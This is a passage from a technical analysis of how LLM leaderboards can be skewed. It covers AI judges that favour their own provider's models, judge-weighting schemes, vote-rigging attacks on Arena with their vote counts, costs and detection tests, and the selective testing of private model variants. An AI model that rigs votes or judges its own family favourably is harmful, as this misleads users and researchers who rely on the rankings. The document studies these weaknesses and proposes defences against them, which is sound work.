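|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
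| 6 | 15 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.79 |

The extra models don't need to be any good, because even the model in last place casts a full vote. This gain comes from their votes and is separate from any advantage of having more candidates. In the original PeerRank run, Margalit and colleagues used two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and one from each of six other companies, so each of those three had twice the voting power of each of the others.

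A bloc gains much more when its members always back each other than when they only lean that way. If the same 12 judges vote on pairs of answers instead of scoring them, a match between a bloc member and an outsider is decided by two of the member's relatives and eight other judges. When the answers are equally good, the eight vote at random and the relatives always back their own, the bloc member wins 75% of the time. If the relatives have only the 6.7-point lean that Awuni and colleagues measured, it wins 53%. These win rates correspond to leads of nearly 190 and about 23 Elo points, and even the smaller lead could reorder closely matched models.

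### Weighting judges by their own rank

One response to weak or biased judges is to count their votes less. Li, Patel and Du (2023), in *PRD*, weight each judge by its own result as a contestant, assuming that models that answer well also judge well. Let $W_{rc}$ be contestant $c$'s win rate according to judge $r$, and $\alpha_r$ the weight of judge $r$. The procedure is:

1. Give every judge the same weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
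2. Calculate each contestant's weighted win rate, $S_c = \sum_r \alpha_r W_{rc}$.
3. Rescale the results so that the best contestant gets 1 and the worst gets 0: $m_c = (S_c - S_{\min})/(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$.
4. Divide by the total to get the new weights, $\alpha_c = m_c / \sum_{c'} m_{c'}$.
5. Return to step 2 and repeat until the weights stop changing.

The rescaling leaves the worst contestant with no influence. Models can still vote on themselves, because Li and colleagues got worse results when they set each judge's weight on itself to zero.

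Weighting of this kind can help a bloc of strong models. Suppose P and Q are related, while X, Y and Z are unrelated and judge alike. The win rates might be:

| Contestant | According to X, Y and Z | According to P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| P | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Y | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Z | 0.10 | 0.07 |

With equal weights, X comes first with 0.76 and P second with 0.74. Steps 3 and 4 then reduce Y's weight to 9% and Z's to zero, and P and Q's combined share rises from 40% to 58%. In the next round, P leads X by 0.758 to 0.742. The weights settle with the bloc holding 60%, and P finishes ahead of X by 0.76 to 0.74, reversing the original order. The bloc gained its majority because Y and Z, which judged fairly, lost weight for performing poorly as contestants.

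Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PiCO*, also assume that good contestants are good judges, but they use an optimiser to search for the weights that correlate most strongly with the scores those weights produce. They also remove the lowest-scoring judges one at a time until 60% are gone. On 15 older models, their ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with people's votes on Arena, compared with 0.84 for PRD and 0.76 for a simple majority vote.

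The assumption explains little of that improvement. When Ning and colleagues took the weights directly from the human ranking, the correlation rose only to 0.82, from 0.80 with equal weights. A bloc could also produce a high correlation between weights and scores, since its members' votes raise both.

In *Decentralized Arena*, Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rank up to 66 models and weight each judge by its current score on the Elo scale. They noticed that LLaMA-3-70B and Gemma-2-27B tended to vote for themselves and their own series. Weighting the judges raised the correlation with Arena only from 0.949 to 0.957 on general questions and from 0.953 to 0.959 on mathematics. Using more judges also improved the correlation, which suggests that the judges' individual quirks were cancelling out. But none of these tests included a deliberate bloc, and the correlation across dozens of models can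 be high even if a few at the top are misplaced.

### Trust and agreement with the majority

ValueArena (2026), a leaderboard that ranks models on traits such as goodness and sarcasm, weights its judges with EigenTrust. In this method judges effectively vote on each other, and a vote counts for more if it comes from a trusted judge. If $C_{ij}$ is the share of judge $i$'s trust that goes to judge $j$, the trust scores $t$ of $n$ judges satisfy

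$$t_j = (1-a)\sum_i t_i\, C_{ij} + \frac{a}{n}$$

The constant $a$ spreads a small part of the trust evenly, so no group can keep all of it, but a group can still keep most of it. Suppose $a$ is 0.15 and three of 12 judges trust only each other, while the other nine trust all 12 equally. The three get 69% of the trust. If they instead trust each other twice as much as they trust outsiders, they get 29%, slightly above their fair share of 25%.

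ValueArena bases trust on agreement with the ranking that the votes imply, so a bloc could not simply declare its members trustworthy. But agreement is a poor guide when the majority shares a mistake. Suppose five judges, three of them related, each make the same 100 comparisons. All five are right on 70. On the other 30, the three related judges make the same mistake and the two independent judges are right. The related judges therefore agree with the majority every time, and the independent judges only 70% of the time. Weighting votes by agreement raises the related judges' share of the vote from 60% to 68%, although they are less accurate.

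With seven independent judges instead of two, the relatives would lose all 30 votes, and their share would fall from 30% to 23%. Agreement is therefore a reasonable defence against a small bloc but does harm when the bloc is large. If judges from different companies share as many errors as Kohli found, most of the panel may belong to one large bloc. ValueArena acknowledges that systematic agreement across its judges "still shows up as 'truth'".

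Kohli tested Dawid–Skene, an established method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among judges. It lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on the main set of examples and raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on another. Weighting each judge by its accuracy, which requires the correct answers, added at most 0.2 points. A method that also used the correlations between judges' errors gained about 1.4 points on one test but did worse than a simple majority vote on another. Weighting can recover little if most judges make the same mistake.

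The choice of questions can also favor agreement. Yin and colleagues keep the questions whose rankings best match the average ranking over all questions. This filters out noise, but it would also remove a question on which a usually low-ranked model did better than the rest.

### Dropping relatives' votes or capping providers

Two simpler rules address blocs directly. A ranker can drop every vote for a model from the judge's own company, or give each company one vote in total and split it among its judges. For the three related models among 12, with the other nine from separate companies and $u = d = 1$ as before, the effects are:

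| Rule | Gain of a member | Loss of an outsider | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every judge counts equally | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Drop same-provider votes | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| One vote per provider | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Both rules | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Dropping same-provider votes stops models from the same provider from raising each other's scores, but all three can still mark down models from other providers. It is the better rule when judges unintentionally overrate models from their own provider, and in the original PeerRank run it would remove only 6 of the 132 pairings of a judge with another model. As with dropping self-votes, different sets of judges then score different models, so the ranker should also correct for each judge's strictness.

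A cap works better against a company that enters extra judges, because the fourth or tenth model adds nothing to its total vote. It also makes useful judges from large companies count for less. Kohli's results suggest that this loses little information, since five judges already provided 90% of the independent information available from nine. With both rules in place, a three-model bloc has no more power over an outsider than a company with one model.

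Both rules depend on knowing which models are related, and company names don't always show this. Many companies build on another company's open model, and Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture raised the overlap in errors by nearly 8 points, slightly more than sharing a company did on the same leaderboard. They also found a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no public link between the two. A cap by company would give those two models two full votes. Grouping judges by how often they make the same mistakes would catch such a pair, but the ranker would need questions with known answers.

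## Fake and strategic votes on public arenas

Anyone can vote on a public arena, including people who may want a particular model to rise, such as a company's staff or someone who has bet on the result. In June 2026, users of the betting site Polymarket could bet on which AI model would be best on a given day. Under the rules, shown in Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* (2026), Arena's leaderboard would settle the bet. The bot-detection company Castle notes in *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* that a bettor who rigs votes need not have any connection to an AI company.

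### Identifying the model, then voting

To rig votes, an attacker works out which model wrote an answer, then votes for the target model or against a rival. Hiding the models' names makes identification harder, but differences in vocabulary, length and phrasing still reveal them. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models and found that fairly simple statistical methods usually recognised the target model's answers. *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) found the same for newer models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, even when the other answer came from a model of the same company or of similar rank. The attacker doesn't have to identify every answer, because they can skip the vote when they are unsure.

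Huang and colleagues then simulated an attack on an offline copy of Arena, built from about 1.7 million real votes. Their attacker identified models correctly 95% of the time and voted only when the target model seemed to be present.

| Target model | Starting rank | Goal | Votes cast | Battles started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2 | 1 | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3 | 1 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
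| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 1 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 129 | 125 | 381 | 24,000 |

The paper's headline figure is roughly a thousand votes, but the last column gives a better idea of the work involved. The attacker seldom meets the target model, so they have to start about 65 battles for every vote.

LLaMA-13B was easy to move partly because it had few votes of its own. If a model has won half of 1,000 battles against equally strong opponents, 30 fake wins would raise its Arena score by 10 points. With 30,000 battles, it would need about 890 for the same gain. The fake wins come to about 3% of the model's battles in both cases, so moving a newly listed model takes far fewer fake votes than moving an established one.

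### Why a vote between two models can move a third

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes most battles, because votes in other battles can also help the target. If the target is just behind a rival, a vote for a third model over that rival lowers the rival's score and may move the target ahead.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, trace this to the Borda count, an election method in which every voter ranks all the candidates. On each ballot, a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it. Suppose ten voters rank three models:

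- five voters rank them B, A, C
- four voters rank them A, B, C
- one voter ranks them C, B, A

B wins with 15 points, ahead of A with 13 and C with 2. Now A's four supporters pretend that B is the worst model and rank the models A, C, B.

| Model | Points with honest ballots | Points after the four voters switch |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 13 |
| B | 15 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 6 |

A now wins, although its own points have not changed and six of the ten voters still prefer B to A.

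Each of these ballots amounts to three battle votes: A against B, A against C, and B against C. A model's Borda points are simply the number of battles it won. The Bradley–Terry model produces the same order when every pair meets equally often. Fitting it means choosing strengths so that each model's predicted wins match its actual wins:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,P(i \text{ beats } j) = \text{wins of } i$$

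where $n_{ij}$ is the number of battles between $i$ and $j$. Against the same opposition, a stronger model always has more predicted wins, so the model with the most wins must get the highest strength. Fitted to the ten ballots, the Bradley–Terry model puts B about 60 Elo points ahead of A. After the four supporters change their votes on B against C, A leads by about 50.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2024 that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes of people with different tastes implicitly gives the Borda count. Fleisig and colleagues rely on this result for the general link between the two methods. Arena doesn't pair all models equally often, so its scores match the Borda count only approximately, though its reweighting should bring them closer.

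The weakness is well known from real elections. Fleisig and colleagues cite research documenting strategic voting in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count for some elections.

### Using every battle

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses this effect. The attacker identifies both models in every battle and casts the vote that most helps the target model against the model ranked one place above it. The researchers tested the attack on about 1.7 million historical votes covering 129 models. Their targets started at around 92nd place on average. In the idealised case where the attacker knows every model's name, 20,000 added votes raised a target by about ten places. Voting only in the target's own battles raised it by about four.

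The Borda effect is clearest in a version of the attack where the target model never appeared in the attacker's battles but still rose five or six places. 100,000 votes from honest voters reduced that gain by only about one place.

Min and colleagues report that a few hundred rigged votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, while Huang and colleagues give a figure of a thousand. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Huang and colleagues leave out the dozens of battles that their attacker skips for each vote cast. In the attack by Min and colleagues, nearly every battle yields a useful vote. Neither number of votes is enough for a large jump in rank.

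Cho and Kim tested an intermediate strategy on about 140,000 battles that the platform released in July 2025. Their attacker votes for the target model when it appears and otherwise votes against any of the three models that led at the start. The target was OpenAI's o3, which started in fifth place.

| Goal for o3 | Votes only for o3 | Also votes against the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd place | 16,800 battles, 564 votes | 2,000 battles, 243 votes |
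| 1st place | 45,800 battles, 1,618 votes | 22,200 battles, 3,066 votes |

Moving a model from fifth to second took relatively few battles, but moving it to first took about 11 times as many. Voting against rivals halved the number of battles needed to reach first place but nearly doubled the number of votes. Limits on battles and limits on votes would therefore affect different attackers.

First place on a leaderboard can depend on very few votes. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) searched for the smallest change to a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models that would replace the top model. Adding nine well-chosen votes was enough, as was reversing three. These numbers measure how fragile the ranking is. A real attack would be harder, because an attacker on the live site can't reverse other people's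 votes or choose which models are compared.

Whether votes can change the top ranks also depends on how close the leading models are. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that deleting a few votes could also change the top ranks on arenas for images, web design and search. But adding votes equal to 5% of the data did not change first place on the image and web-design arenas that Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested.

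Confidence intervals are meant to show when models are nearly tied. Oyarhoseini and colleagues therefore repeated the search at one rank boundary in each dataset, this time requiring the lower model to finish far enough ahead that the two intervals didn't overlap. This took 13 times as many changes on average. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place in the Arena data, the number of reversed votes needed rose from one to 12. Readers who look at the rank spread instead of the raw rank are therefore harder to fool, though 12 votes out of 57,477 is still not many.

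### Ten thousand votes for each of 55 models

Fleisig and colleagues tested how far an attacker could raise an arbitrary model's rank. They took a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. For each model in turn, they added up to 10,000 strategic votes, about 10% of the data, and recorded the best rank it reached.

They compared two ways of voting. In the first, which Min and colleagues used, the voter calculates for every battle which vote would help the target model more, which requires refitting the scores repeatedly. In the second, the voter follows a rule of thumb that needs no calculation, backing the target model when it appears and the weaker model when it doesn't.

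| With up to 10,000 added votes | Calculated votes | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain by any model | 20 places | 15 places |
| Models that gained more than ten places | 23 | 21 |
| Models that moved into the top five | 8 | 15 |

Many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 votes. Models just below a dense cluster of slightly better ones gained the most, since a few extra points there can move a model up many places. Models near the very top were harder to move, partly because they had already been in more battles.

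These results assume that the attacker knows which models are in each battle. In a separate test, Fleisig and colleagues' identification methods worked well for most open models but were often wrong for OpenAI's proprietary ones. The researchers consider this good enough for the rule of thumb, but they did not rerun the main simulation with those mistakes. The paper also covers two attacks that need no dishonest votes: adding models to the leaderboard and choosing prompts that suit the target.

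### From 100,000 votes to 5 million

An attacker who can supply a tenth of all votes has a great deal of power over any poll, but on a large leaderboard that can mean hundreds of thousands of votes. Arena's text leaderboard now has more than 5 million, according to Fleisig and colleagues.

They repeated their simulations on datasets from a quarter to twice the original size. Adding the same percentage of votes gave about the same gain in rank, so the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number already on the leaderboard. This is because a given gain in score requires fake wins equal to a fixed share of a model's battles, as the calculation with 30 and 890 fake wins shows.

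If this trend continued up to 5 million votes, the 10,000 votes in the main experiment would become 500,000, and the 2,000 votes for a gain of two or three places would become 100,000. That is a long extrapolation, since the largest dataset tested had about 200,000 votes, some of them resampled. The live site also has about 300 models instead of 55. On a more crowded leaderboard, a few points may move a model up more places, so an attack might need fewer votes.

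The early 2025 simulations are also dated. The text leaderboard has about three times as many votes as the copies that Huang, Min and their colleagues used, so their figures should roughly triple for models whose own vote counts have grown in step. New models don't have that protection, and neither do Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, which Fleisig and colleagues put at around 100,000 votes. Their results apply directly to leaderboards of that size.

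### What accounts and bot checks add to the cost

The simulations show how many votes an attacker needs if nobody intervenes. Huang and colleagues, who worked with the platform's developers, also modelled what an attack costs when the operator does:

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

$N$ is the number of actions the attack needs, counting every battle the attacker starts, and $m$ is the number that one account can take. The half-brackets mean rounding up. The last term is the one-off cost of building a method to identify models. With no defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the total is roughly the last term, which the researchers estimate at $440. Arena has always had some protection, including bot detection, so a real attack would have cost more.

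A login requirement raises the cost of an account, and a rate limit lowers $m$. Both are needed, because a single account can cast all of an attacker's votes if there is no limit, and an attacker who reaches the limit can come back as a new visitor if no login is required.

For example, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 206,000 battles. With a lifetime limit of 100 battles per account, that would require 2,060 accounts. If each account cost $5 (an invented figure), the total would be about $10,000. That would put off a fan or a small bettor, but it is little money for an AI company before a product launch. A limit that resets every day would cost a patient attacker less.

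Logging in takes honest visitors almost no effort, because most already have an email or social media account. But Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. A login requirement could then change what the ranking measures.

CAPTCHAs are puzzles meant to tell people from bots. Paid services solve them automatically, so the puzzles only add a small cost to each battle. That cost adds up most for attackers who start 65 battles for each vote, but honest visitors have to solve the puzzles too.

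Another proposed defence, rejecting repeated prompts or giving them less weight, looks weaker now than it did in January 2025. Huang and colleagues, who suggested it, expected an attacker to need a new identification method for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, or some $450,000 for 206,000 battles. But the methods of Min and colleagues, and of Cho and Kim, also worked on prompts they had not been trained on, so an attacker with such a method avoids that cost.

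Fleisig and colleagues propose stopping visitors from viewing many battles without voting. This would block an attacker who skips battles until the target model appears, but it would do little against one who can benefit from voting in every battle.

In January 2025, Huang and colleagues reported that Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users, and was adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA. Visitors can now create accounts, but Arena's front page does not make clear whether they need one to vote. No published study has tested the current defences as a whole, and Castle likewise concludes that the cost of rigging Arena today is unknown.

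### Catching dishonest voters

An operator can also look for suspicious patterns in the votes. Huang and colleagues proposed a statistical test that asks how likely a voter's choices would be if the voter were honest. For a voter with choices $x_1$ to $x_n$, the test statistic is

$$T = -2 \ln \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{honest voter})$$

A high $T$ means the voter made an unusual set of choices. The operator compares the voter's $T$ with the values for simulated honest voters and flags the voter if fewer than 1% of the simulated voters score as high. The test therefore also flags about one honest voter in 100.

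The test caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target model was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking in those battles, since their votes looked normal. Huang and colleagues then tried adding a little noise to the published scores, so that anyone copying the ranking would copy its errors and stand out. More noise exposed more attackers, but it also put more models in the wrong place on the leaderboard.

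Min and colleagues ran the same test against their own attack, and the test was effective at first. When the attacker cast about a fifth of the votes honestly, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the target model lost less than 15% of its gain in rank.

They also tried filtering votes regardless of who cast them. Their strictest filter threw out any vote for an underdog when the favourite's predicted chance of winning was above 70%, but target models still rose six or seven places. The filter would also seriously distort honest results. A model that trails another by 200 points should still win 24% of their battles, and deleting those wins would make the stronger model look unbeatable.

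Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking for voters whose choices always help the same model, because an honest person's votes should help it in some battles and hurt it in others. To estimate roughly how many votes this check needs, suppose each honest vote is equally likely to help or hurt any given model. The chance that ten votes in a row all help it is then 1 in 1,024. But an operator who doesn't know which of 300 models is being promoted must check them all, so up to 29% (300/1,024) of honest people with ten votes could be flagged by mistake. With 20 votes per person, that falls to at most 0.03%.

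The check therefore catches people who vote a lot but not an attacker who casts only five votes from each account. That attacker would need 20,000 accounts to cast 100,000 votes, which is expensive. Detection and logins work better together, because detection forces the attacker to buy more accounts and the login requirement makes each one cost money. The operator then has to find groups of accounts that act alike. Castle also recommends this, though it has an interest in selling that service.

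### Has anyone rigged Arena?

No publicly confirmed case of vote rigging on a public arena exists. In January 2025, Arena's developers stated in the paper by Huang and colleagues that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard, though they have an interest in its reputation. Unconfirmed anonymous claims of successful rigging have circulated online. The vote-rigging studies don't show whether anyone has rigged a live leaderboard, because they all used offline data to avoid corrupting the real ranking.

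The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance. Tests by Min and colleagues suggest that a careful attacker could look much like an ordinary visitor, and outsiders see only part of the voting data.

The nearest parallel comes from music. In June 2026 the song "Earrings" by Malcolm Todd jumped to the top of Spotify's daily US chart, while users of the betting site Kalshi were betting on whether he would have a number one that month. According to Castle, Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but Kalshi had already paid out. No public evidence connects the streams to Todd or to anyone who placed a bet.

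Bets on Arena have the same weak point. Castle describes a Polymarket bet on which company will have the top text model at noon, Eastern Time, on December 31, 2026. Fake votes would have to remain in the count only until then, and removing them in January would not recover the money. Arena could reduce the risk by checking new votes before they count towards the public score, but the leaderboard would update more slowly.

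## Entering many models and keeping the best score

A company can raise its leaderboard score without faking votes by entering several versions of a model, letting visitors vote on all of them, and publishing only the version that scores highest. That version's score will usually be too high, because picking the highest score favors versions that got lucky in the voting.

### The best of ten equal entries

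Suppose a company enters ten equally good models. Each one's score is its true strength plus a normally distributed error from chance variation in the votes. A single model has a 16% chance of scoring more than one standard error above its true strength. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is $1 - 0.841^{10}$, or 82%.

To find the average size of the effect, let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that one entry's error is below $x$ standard errors. All $N$ errors are below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^N$, and the expected error of the best entry, in standard errors, is

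$$e_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left[\Phi(x) - \Phi(x)^N\right] dx$$

For $N = 10$ this is about 1.54. The standard error is about 11 Elo points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000, so luck alone produces the following average gains.

| Equal entries | Gain in standard errors | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points | 7 points |
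| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

The first few extra entries bring most of the gain. Going from 10 to 50 adds less than going from one to five.

Luck inflates the top score somewhat even if every company enters only one model, because ranking models by score favors those that got lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on tests with fixed tasks in *SOTA or Luck?*. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks from each test, found the winner on that set, and compared its score there with its score on the full test. They then scaled the average difference to the size of the full test to estimate how much luck had raised the winner's score.

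On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%, and an estimated 0.9 percentage points of that score came from luck. The top score on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. To check their correction for luck, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of each test's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 tests, the correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 to 0.7 points.

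### Private testing before Llama 4

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried to count the private variants on Arena. From January to March 2025, they ran a script that started about 150 battles a day and asked the models who they were. The script found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard. It found another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. It found none from academic laboratories. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests on the platform, alongside more than 400 public models.

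A model's replies about its own identity are not always reliable. Several variants that called themselves ChatGPT were the platform's own experiments, and two of the 27 variants attributed to Meta were identified from a single reply each. But about half of the 27 named Meta or its Llama models more than 20 times, so the attribution to Meta is probably right overall.

The count does not show how much Meta gained, because Meta's private scores are not public, some variants may have been candidates for different models in the Llama 4 family, and Meta may not have chosen by score alone.

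Singh and colleagues therefore ran their own test, submitting two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B to Arena without telling the platform. Several of them work at Cohere, the AI company that makes the model and competes on Arena. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Each score's 95% interval was about 21 points either way, so two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about 27% of the time. The gap is ordinary noise, but a company that can keep the better copy and drop the other still benefits from it, in this case by 8.5 points over the average of the two.

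They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so visitors probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

### Were the simulated variants equally good?

The paper's best-known figures come from a simulation in which testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Luck cannot explain a gain that large, because with 3,000 votes each, the top score among 20 equally good variants would be only about 12 points higher by chance.

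The simulated variants were not equal. Singh and colleagues gave each one its own true strength, drawn from a normal distribution around 1200, and then added the noise from the votes. The two sources of variation combine:

$$\text{expected gain} = e_N \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

The share of the gain that comes from luck is $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 / (\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2)$. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, $\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$ has to be about 27 points. If each variant had 3,000 votes, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ was 6.3 points, so luck accounts for only about 3 of the 50 points. The other 47 come from choosing a variant that visitors actually prefer.

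Singh and colleagues also estimated the gain from 50 identical variants at 17.7 points. This is too high because they approximated $e_N$ as $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, which overestimates it when $N$ is this small. The exact figure is 14.3. A summary box in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, which conflicts with the 50 points from 20 variants and may be left over from an earlier version.

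They call the whole gain selection bias. The name is misleading for the part that comes from real differences between variants, because the chosen variant's score is accurate. They point out that this part never disappears, however many votes come in, and it still gives a company a real advantage. In another of their simulations, a company whose models were worse on average tested several and kept the best, and it outranked a better company that could enter only one.

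### Arena's reply

The platform published a reply, which disputes six claims.

| Criticism | Arena's reply | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing can add 100 points | The simulation's spread was arbitrary. Fifty tests with 3,000 votes add about 11 points, and fresh votes remove the gain. | Right about luck, but fresh votes do not remove the gain from real differences |
| Identical copies get different scores | The confidence intervals overlap. | Right, but the copies were still several places apart |
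| Large companies get special treatment | Any company can test as many variants as capacity allows. Cohere tested nine, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. | The comparison leaves out Meta and Google |
| The policy was unstated | The policy has been public since March 2024. | The same reply promises to "explicitly state" in future that companies can test several variants |
| Open-source models make up only 8.8% | The figure is 40.9% with open-weight models such as Llama included. | The two sides use different definitions |
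| Training on Arena data can bring a 112% gain | The experiment used a different test, with an AI judge. | Right, and the paper's abstract names that test |

Arena's figure of 11 points is close to the 14 that the simple formula gives for 50 equal variants. Ties make results less variable, which could explain part of the difference.

Arena also argues that helping companies find their best model is good for everyone. That is a fair point about the model a company releases, but it doesn't help readers judge the score. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) complained that the platform's first response, on social media, did not address cherry-picking. He wanted a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its maker had tested and all of their scores.

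Such a footnote would let readers discount a lead. Suppose an equally good model would achieve a given lead by luck only 1% of the time. With ten independent entries, the chance that at least one achieves it is nearly 10%.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reverses this calculation to find how many hidden variants a company could have tested before its lead stopped being good evidence that it has a better model. On tests with fixed questions, the number depends on how similar the variants are, because related models tend to miss the same questions, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. In the paper's examples, 27 related variants had the same effect as 5 to 19 independent ones. On an arena, each battle has its own prompt and voter, so the errors in the variants' scores should be closer to independent.

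They also checked 394 pairs of neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used fixed tests. Even assuming the company had tested only one model, just three of the leads were statistically significant. For most neighbouring ranks, then, the ordinary margin of error is already too large to support a firm conclusion, so hidden testing matters mainly for the few clear leads.

### The current rules

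In its reply, Arena promised a "provisional" label for some pre-tested models. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* applied the label only if the model's developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and removed it after 2,000 fresh votes. Since September 18, 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, every model that was tested anonymously before its release has carried a "preliminary" tag until it has enough fresh votes.

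The rules that Arena (2026) last updated on April 30 still allow companies to test several private variants, as far as capacity permits. The main conditions are:

- Each variant has its own code name and stays in testing until it has at least 1,000 votes and a stable score, or until the company withdraws it.
- Arena shares the result privately with the company and removes the variant from the site.
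- Once a test of a public model begins, the company cannot stop it, and Arena publishes the score.
- The leaderboard lists only "first-party foundation models" that are available to the public. A score can appear up to two weeks before release if the company publicly commits to the release and confirms in writing that the model will be the same.
- If the released model turns out to be different, or the company withdraws access within 30 days, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard.

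The requirement that the released model match the one on the leaderboard addresses the problem with Llama 4, where Meta released a different model. Singh and colleagues also asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. These two changes would limit selection most directly, but Arena has adopted neither. Its rules set no fixed cap and do not require disclosure of how many variants a company tested.

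How well the preliminary tag works depends on whether Arena keeps counting the old votes. Suppose a company keeps the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants after 1,000 votes each, so that its score starts about 22 points too high. If Arena keeps counting those votes, the excess falls to about 7 points after 2,000 fresh votes and 2 points after 9,000. If it counts only fresh votes, the excess disappears immediately. The rules do not specify which method Arena uses. Either way, a preliminary score can appear at launch, when it is likely to attract the most attention.

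### Clones help even when the voters are ideal

Private testing works because the losing variants never appear on the public leaderboard. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company can also gain when all its entries stay on the leaderboard.

In one formal analysis, each company has a fixed set of different models and decides how many copies of each to enter. Every pair of entries gets the same number of votes, $s$, and the platform ranks the entries by fitting a Bradley–Terry model. Companies want first place, either overall or on a smaller leaderboard, such as one for open-weight or low-cost models, so a company might enter a model that cannot win overall.

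Earlier research had shown that clones can distort Bradley–Terry rankings when voters have different tastes. Hays and colleagues remove that problem by assuming that the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With unlimited votes, the ranking would be correct and a clone would gain nothing. With limited votes, adding a clone has two effects:

- The clone gets its own votes and so its own chance of a lucky score. Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect, and it always helps the company.
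- All the other models now also face the clone, which changes their estimated scores slightly. This "new competitor" effect can help or harm the company, but it becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair.

They prove that when both numbers are large enough, one more copy pays off for any model that has a real but uncertain chance of first place on a leaderboard its company cares about. The simplest case has $n$ companies with one equally good model each. If one company enters $k$ copies, its chance of having the top model is

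$$\frac{k}{k + n - 1}$$

With ten companies, three copies raise the chance from 10% to 25%, and ten copies raise it to 53%.

Hays and colleagues estimated the effect by simulating new votes, taking Arena's scores from January 1, 2026 as the models' true strengths. Adding a single clone moved some models up seven or more places. The gains were largest on leaderboards such as coding, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and much smaller on the main text leaderboard. Models in a dense cluster gained the most, while those at the very top and bottom gained little. Clusters are common, since the top model at the time led the 20th by only about 56 points, a 58% win rate.

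The simulation ranks a model by its best copy and lets every copy compete fully. Arena can retire older models from battles, so a real clone might not compete for as long.

### Letting companies rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each company submits a ranking of its own models. The platform calculates scores as usual, then lowers any model that scores above one its company ranked higher:

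$$\text{corrected score of } j = \min\{\text{scores of } j \text{ and of every model its company ranks above } j\}$$

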